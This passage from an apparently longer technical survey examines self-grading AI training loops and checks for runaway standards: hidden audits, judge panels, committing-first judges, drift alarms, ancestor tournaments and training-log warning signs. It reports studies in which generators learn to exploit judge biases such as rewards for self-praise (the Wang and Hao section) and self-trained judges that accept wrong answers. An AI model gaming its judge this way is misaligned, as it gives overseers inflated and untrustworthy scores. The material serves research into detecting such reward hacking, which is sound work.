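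Wahi found no fixed check for whether a judge ranks harms sensibly. One contract contained an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal and a stray semicolon. The agent reported the illegal term, but the judge failed the agent for not reporting the semicolon. Fixed checks also can't establish whether a new rule is legitimate. A limit on contract length may come from a professional standard, or the optimiser may have inferred the same number from three cases that happened to fail. The two rules could be identical, but only the first has a reason that would hold for other contracts.

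Human reviewers miss errors and sometimes change correct outputs into wrong ones, so their effect has to be measured like that of any other check. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

It also matters whose judgement the anchor contains. Yu and colleagues trained R-Few on human questions from one subject at a time and found that each subject's questions tended to help most with that subject. They present this as a way to steer the system, but it also means that whoever selects the examples decides which abilities grow, even if nobody has agreed on what the system is for. Li and colleagues want a named person or institution to have the authority to set and revise the goal, but they leave it to society to judge whether the goal is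 legitimate.

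## Checks that detect a runaway standard

A loop's own score rises both when its outputs improve and when its standard runs away. Detecting a runaway therefore requires comparing the score with a measurement that training doesn't influence. The most direct one is a *hidden audit*, which checks outputs against known answers withheld from both the judge and training.

### The hidden audit

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, audited a self-grading loop like the one Yuan and colleagues built. Qwen3-4B answered each grade-school mathematics problem four times and judged its own answers without a reference solution. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and turned off its extended reasoning to keep its accuracy low. For the audit, Zhou used a program to check the model's answers to 1,319 separate questions against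 stored solutions.

The main result of an audit is the judge–truth gap, the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Let $a$ be the generator's accuracy, $f$ the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts) and $m$ the false-negative rate (the share of right answers that it rejects). The judge accepts a share $a(1-m) + (1-a)f$ of all answers. Subtracting $a$ gives

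$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - am.$$

The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything ($f = 1$ and $m = 0$), where it equals $1-a$. If a generator is right 90 per cent of the time, no judge can overstate the generator's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

| | Before self-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers the judge accepted | 0.716 | 0.938 |
| Share that were correct | 0.209 | 0.202 |
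| Judge–truth gap | 0.507 | 0.735 |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 0.651 | 0.906 |

The last row comes from one run, and the other figures after training are averages over three. The judge's scores rose steadily while accuracy stayed near 20 per cent. But about two-thirds of the final gap between them existed before self-training began, because the untrained judge already accepted most wrong answers. Anyone who audited only the finished model would have attributed the whole gap to training.

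The gap can also be small when the judge is poor. If half the answers are right and the judge misjudges 40 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, its errors cancel and the gap is zero. Zhou therefore also subtracts the share of wrong answers accepted from the share of right answers accepted. This difference fell from 0.31 to 0.06, so by the end the judge hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead but still trained with DPO, the gap barely changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so DPO wasn't the cause.

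The gap was much smaller when the generator was usually right. Models that wrote out their reasoning began with accuracies of 0.76 to 0.88, and self-training left gaps of 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions where the model started at 0.89, the judge was slightly too strict and the gap was −0.04. The ceiling limits the gap but doesn't predict it. On hard problems from the MATH collection, an untrained model that reasoned at length was right 64 per cent of the time, so the ceiling was 0.36, but the gap was only 0.09. A better guide to the danger is $f(1-a)$, measured before training, because it also accounts for how often the judge accepts wrong answers. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, which at first accepted only 13 per cent of its own wrong answers.

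When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, changing only the random seed, the judge's acceptance rate rose sharply in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. A clean audit of one run therefore doesn't show that a training recipe is safe.

An audit also has to test the kind of task the loop trains on, and repeat the test as training continues. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model judge a known fault by adding 0.5 to its score whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The generator learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. In instruction-following training, the exploitation began at step 116 for favoured words, step 301 for a favoured format and step 478 for self-praise, so an audit at step 100 would have missed all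 three.

Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on a test of instruction following from 31.7 to 23.7, while training without the bonus raised it to 33.3. Yet the model trained with the bonus went from 10.3 to 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark. The researchers suspect that the language model that judges Arena-Hard shares some of the preferences the generator had learned to satisfy.

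### Why more judges didn't help

A panel of several judges can still accept most wrong answers. Zhou had models from three families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) score the self-trained model's answers, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. The panel accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers, and the average over three runs was 65 per cent. A larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters accepted 77 per cent on its own.

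Requiring agreement works well when judges make unrelated mistakes. These judges had no reference solution, so all three were responding to how plausible an answer looked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all wrong answers look plausible, and that each judge accepts 90 per cent of the plausible ones and 10 per cent of the others. Each judge then accepts half the wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept a wrong answer 12.5 per cent of the time. Because the same answers tend to fool them all, they do so 36.5 per cent of the time. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, the figure rises to 73 per cent.

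After self-training in the experiment, all three judges accepted 255 wrong answers whose earlier versions they had not all accepted. For 117 of these, none of the judges had accepted the earlier version. Training directly against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41 to 73 per cent. A fourth judge that had played no part in training also accepted wrong answers more often.

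Zhou proves that, under this model of shared plausibility, if an extra "yes" can only help an answer, no voting rule will reject answers that every judge finds convincing. The result doesn't cover a panel in which one member responds to something other than plausibility, for instance by running a program. Even an unusually strict member helps. Llama accepted 57 per cent of the wrong answers by itself, so it provided nearly all the panel's resistance.

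### Making the judge answer first

Qwen3-4B could solve 93 per cent of these problems when it was allowed to reason, yet it approved wrong answers to them. Zhou attributes this to *candidate dependence*, the influence of the answer shown to a judge on its verdict. (Zhou calls this anchoring, which is unrelated to anchors in the sense used here.) When told to solve the problem itself before scoring, the judge still accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers.

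Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer, with the candidate still in view, before comparing the two. The judge could accept the candidate only if they matched. False acceptances fell to 1.2 per cent on 128 questions.

If the judge reaches its answer independently, it can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its error rate, which was about 0.07. The earlier rate of 0.719 was far above that limit, so the displayed answers must have been influencing the judge. Zhou attributes the whole improvement to committing first, but the method also replaced a free judgement with a strict matching rule, and some of the benefit may come from that. In the Gemma experiments, the committing judge could also write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write only 256.

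Zhou also used this kind of verdict as the training reward and hid the candidate from the judge entirely. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method prevented the inflation, but the generator's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

The method needs a judge that can solve the task. In a programming test, Zhou drew 16 programs for each of 120 problems and kept the one the judge rated highest. Committing first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out stories and most advice. And if the judge shares its weights with the generator, both may make the same mistake. After the majority-vote collapse, for example, a judge with the generator's weights would also have committed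 to "1".

### Rescoring with an earlier judge

The other checks don't need correct answers to the loop's new outputs, though most need some other information from outside. The cheapest is to save an early copy of the judge and some early outputs, then have both the old and the new judge score both the old and the new outputs. These scores are invented:

| | Early outputs | Current outputs |
|---|---|---|
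| Early judge | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Current judge | 3.6 | 4.1 |

The loop's own score has risen by 1.1 points, from 3.0 to 4.1. The early judge scores the current outputs only 0.2 points higher than the early ones. The current judge scores the unchanged early outputs 0.6 points higher than the early judge did, so that much of the rise is leniency. The remaining 0.3 points are extra credit that the current judge gives specifically to the generator's current outputs. This last part deserves the closest look because it could come from either a runaway standard or a judge that has learned to recognise real improvements. People have to read some of the outputs to tell which.

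An early judge can also misjudge later outputs. When Zhou froze the untrained 4-billion-parameter judge, it accepted 65 per cent of the original model's wrong answers and 89 per cent of the self-trained model's, so it would have confirmed the false improvement. Much of the widening gap was therefore over-optimisation. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a fixed judge can come to agree less with people simply because the cases it scores have changed.

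*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) has the current judge keep rescoring a fixed set of 200 items that people have labelled. New outputs from the generator can't affect those items, so only a change in the judge can move the result. After every five outputs, Li's program draws one of the items and uses it to update a series of bets that the average difference between the judge's scores and people's has moved. Each bet starts with a stake of 1 and raises an alarm if the stake reaches 100. If nothing has changed, the stake isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. With ten bets (on five qualities, each of which could move up or down), the chance of any false alarm is at most 10 per cent, however often people check the results.

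The usual practice is to repeat an ordinary significance test on recent scores each time a new score arrives. Every test can produce a false alarm by chance, and repeated testing did so in 75 per cent of streams where nothing had changed. Li's method detected a real switch to a newer, more lenient judge in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With only 50 items, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

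In a self-grading loop, the alarm responds to any lasting change in the average difference, even if the judge has moved closer to people's scores. It can also miss a change that barely affects the average. The newer judge's average correctness score moved by only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it scored 30 per cent of the items differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing any replacement judge on frozen items and checking the order of the scores as well as their average. If all the scores have moved together, a correction is enough. If the order has changed, the old outputs need rescoring. If the new judge can no longer tell the items apart, it should not be used. Li adds that when people's own standard shifts, the old labels are no longer a fair reference and need replacing.

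### Tournaments against ancestors

Coevolution researchers have long needed checks of this kind, because a score against current opponents rises if the opponents get worse. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) distinguishes between progress against current opponents, past opponents, and all possible opponents. Testing new champions against old ones exposes cycling, because a new champion then loses to an old one.

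A *master tournament* pits the champion of each generation against the opposing champions of all generations. With 500 generations, that takes 250,000 matches. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, cut this to 2,500 by sampling every tenth generation of simulated creatures that fought over a cube. In one run, the champion from about generation 110 beat every sampled opponent, including those that evolved hundreds of generations later. Selection still replaced it with a creature that did slightly better against the current opponent but lost to later ones.

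Counting wins can be misleading. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) gives the example of a strategy that beats 499 of 500 opponents and another that beats 498, but the second beats the first. The paper's *dominance tournament* records a new champion only if that champion beats every previous dominant strategy. This takes far fewer matches than playing every pair, but it leaves out most of the detail. In *ShuttleArena* (2026), where simulated badminton players train against earlier versions of themselves, the full grid of results showed that later players usually beat earlier ones but could remain weak against an older style.

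A system that beats all its ancestors may still do poorly against other opponents. Miconi and Channon also tested creatures against populations from separate runs. The champion from generation 110 did much worse there than those from generations 340 and 360, although all three had perfect records in their own run. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that fight for control of a simulated computer, then tested them against 294 programs written by people. Programs evolved against a single opponent could together beat or match 283 of the 294, but each one beat only about 28 per cent. Programs evolved over many rounds against all their predecessors became more general.

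These tournaments work because the rules of the game decide who wins. With essays or advice, a judge has to decide whether the new answer beats the old one, and if that judge has drifted with the generator, the new answer will tend to win. A language-model tournament therefore needs a referee from outside the loop. (POET's ANNECS count avoids this problem, because a fixed walking reward scores the archived walkers.)

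### Cross-scoring by judges with different histories

One check is to have two separately developed judges score the same outputs. In *JET* (2026), by Teng, Cai and An, one judge was a program that a language model had revised for 20 rounds, using clothing-shopping tasks with known rewards. The other followed a fixed list of rules. The researchers froze both judges and used each to guide the development of a shopping agent for other kinds of product. They then had both judges score the same 500 attempts by each agent, and compared the scores with true rewards that neither judge had seen.

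The revised judge had a lower average error than the fixed judge on both agents. The errors were 0.18 against 0.28 on the agent the revised judge had guided, and 0.17 against 0.24 on the agent the fixed judge had guided. The second comparison is more informative, because a judge might do well only on outputs shaped to suit it. But on the 15 attempts by its own agent that had failed completely, the revised judge gave an average score of about 0.40, while the fixed judge gave 0.15. The overall average doesn't show this problem because complete failures were rare.

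Without the true rewards, the researchers would have known only that the judges disagreed. Disagreement is still useful because it shows people which outputs to examine. In a self-grading loop, one could run two copies with different seeds and have each judge also score the other copy's generator. If each judge clearly prefers its own generator's answers, at least one of the standards has changed along with its generator. Agreement between the judges is less conclusive, as the three-family panel showed.

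Checking only the final choice would have missed most of the judges' effect on the results. In the searches that started from an undeveloped program, agents guided by the fixed judge finished with an average reward of 0.70, compared with 0.78 for those guided by the revised judge. Picking the best program found under the fixed judge would have closed only about a tenth of that difference. The rest came from better programs that those searches never produced.

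### Changing the words around a policy

Some agents write themselves a library of instructions, called skills, while they train. A skill stays in the library only if it helps the current policy, and evaluators then test the policy with that same library. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this rewards a fit between policy and library that may not survive any change. The paper's audit, CODA, keeps the policy and tasks fixed and has an outside language model alter the skills in three ways: rewording them without changing the meaning, making them incomplete or cluttered, or replacing the strategy with a wrong one.

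Across six combinations of method and task, the worst of the three changes lowered the success rate by 4.9 to 12.6 points, erasing 52 to 93 per cent of the library's gain over having no skills. The effect of rewording alone ranged from 0.9 to 12.6 points. In three cases rewording did more harm than either of the other changes, which would be surprising if the policy was following the meaning of the instructions. Feng and colleagues conclude that the policy had overfitted to the instructions' phrasing.

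An average can understate the disruption from rewording, because tasks that go from failure to success offset tasks that go from success to failure. After rewording, 13 to 23 per cent of tasks changed outcome, compared with 6 to 8 per cent when the researchers repeated the test unchanged. Feng and colleagues insist that the party under test must not do the rewording, since it could choose harmless changes.

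CODA tests a policy, but people could test a judge in a similar way by rewording its grading instructions and checking whether it still ranks the same answers in the same order. If the order changes, the judge has come to depend on wording that nobody meant to matter, but the check would miss a bias that stays the same across rewordings.

### Measuring an evaluator's influence

The protocol in *EPC* measures how much an evaluator's preferences on one kind of task affect an agent's behaviour on another. The agent chooses among 11 strategies, each a short instruction placed before the task. The probabilities of choosing each strategy start equal or carry over from earlier training. In each round, the evaluator compares an answer written under the chosen strategy with one from a standard strategy. A win adds 0.08 to the chosen strategy's probability and a loss subtracts 0.04. The program then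 rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

The agent trains for 30 rounds on text tasks alone, and separately on tasks about images described in words. It then trains on each kind again, starting from the weights it learned on the other. If $w_B$ holds the weights after training on task B alone, and $w_{A \to B}$ those after training on A and then B, the coupling is

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert w_{A \to B} - w_B \rVert}{\lVert w_B \rVert}.$$

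If two strategies have weights of 0.5 and 0.5 after B alone, and 0.8 and 0.2 after A then B, $\gamma$ is 0.6. Under the protocol, values above 0.5 count as substantial and values below 0.2 count as weak.

A high value doesn't show that the evaluator's preferences are wrong, because a strategy may deserve to carry over. Random verdicts could also leave the two sets of weights far apart, so it would help to compare $\gamma$ with the difference between repeated runs on B alone. A low value is also ambiguous. When DeepSeek's model evaluated its own answers, coupling was zero in 97 per cent of runs, but *EPC* warns that the model may have been unable to tell good answers from bad. The results may also no longer apply once a company updates the model behind a service, which can happen within weeks.

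### Warning signs in the training log

Ordinary training records can give an earlier warning than any of these tests, with less work. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, the first signs appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. One example is a steady fall in the model's uncertainty about the next word, from around 0.4 to below 0.05. The guide recommends setting limits for such signs before the run starts. Each sign also has harmless causes.

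| Sign | What may have gone wrong | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers get longer | The judge favours length, or the text repeats itself | Harder questions that need more steps |
| Answers get less varied | The generator is settling on one response | The generator has found the right answer |
| KL divergence jumps | The generator is moving towards outputs the judge misreads | The generator has learned something new |
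| The reward jumps | The generator has found a shortcut | It has learned the required format, or the questions got easier |
| All attempts at a question earn the same reward | The attempts share a mistake, or the judge accepts everything | All the attempts are right |

The same fault can also change output length in either direction. In Zhou's Qwen runs, the wrong answers that fooled the judge became shorter on average. In the Gemma runs that went wrong, outputs became longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14 per cent to between 40 and 44 per cent. A check for growing length would have detected the fault in the Gemma runs but not in the Qwen runs.

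Variety is just as hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues found that programs from separate runs behaved more alike as they got better at beating human-written opponents, so an alarm triggered by falling variety would have gone off during real progress. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes the opposite problem in R-Zero, whose average mathematics score with a 4-billion-parameter model fell from 49.1 to 42.9 by the fifth round. *R-Diverse* attributes the fall to a "diversity illusion", in which the training questions are less varied than they appear.

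A better use of the log is to look at the outputs with the highest reward. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studied student models trained on a teacher model's scores and sorted their answers into tenths by score. In one setting, the answers in the top tenth were unusually long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. In another, correctness rose with the score. People can read a sample of the top tenth in minutes, though for difficult questions they will need the correct answers to compare against.

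### What happens when people select on an audit

If people use an audit to pick the best of several checkpoints, the winner's score will overstate its accuracy. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70 per cent, and each is tested on 100 questions with independent errors. Chance gives each score a typical error of 4.6 points, and the best of the 20 will score about 79 per cent on average. The best of 3 checkpoints would score about 74 per cent, and the best of 20 tested on 1,319 questions would score about 72 per cent.

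Fresh questions remove that kind of error, but repeated selection can do more lasting harm. An audit has its own faults, such as wrong entries in the answer key or missing topics. If people keep whichever models and training recipes raise the audit score, they also favour those that score higher because of these faults. The audit then acts as a slow reward, even though no training step uses it.

In Zhou's programming test, selection widened the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate without any training. The acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20 for a randomly chosen program and by 0.59 when the judge picked the best of 16, while the true pass rate rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. That judge was far easier to fool than an answer key, so selecting on a good audit should do less damage, but selection still favors outputs that fool the audit.

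Ancestor tournaments lose their value for the same reason. Simione and Nolfi describe earlier experiments in which predator and prey robots evolved against an archive of all past champions. The robots became better at beating the archive but were less effective than robots evolved without it. Because the robots had trained against the archive, it could no longer serve as a test.

Teng and colleagues avoided this by using 500 tasks to develop the judge, another 300 to choose the final version and a further 300 only to report its error. A loop that runs for months needs a supply of these reporting sets, because each one becomes a selection set once somebody acts on its result. The sets also need to be large enough to give reliable scores. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.305 on the 128-question sample that Zhou used for some experiments, but 0.209 on all 1,319 questions.

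### The checks compared

| Check | What it detects | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden audit | Wrong answers that the judge accepts | Faults on tasks outside the audit, and matters of taste | Known answers kept away from judge and training |
| Panel of judges | Mistakes peculiar to one judge | Answers that all the judges find plausible | Several models, preferably with different kinds of evidence |
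| Judge that answers first | Plausible wrong answers | Mistakes the judge would make itself | A judge that can solve the task, and answers a program can match |
| Frozen early judge | Changes in how the current judge scores | Outputs that fool the early judge too | Saved judges and outputs |
| Current judge on labelled items | A lasting change in the judge's average score | Changes in order that leave the average alone, and new kinds of output | About 200 human-labelled items for a subtle change |
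| Ancestor tournament | Cycling and lost skills | Weaknesses that no ancestor exploits | Saved generators and a referee from outside the loop |
| Cross-scoring | Standards that have diverged | Biases the judges share | Judges with separate histories, and true rewards to settle disagreements |
| Reworded skills (CODA) | Dependence on exact wording | Biases that survive rewording | An independent rewriter and a test of success |
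| EPC | An evaluator's preferences carrying over between kinds of task | Whether those preferences are right | Repeated runs with a fixed version of the evaluator |
| Warning signs | Abrupt changes during training | Slow inflation of the reward | Training logs and limits set in advance |
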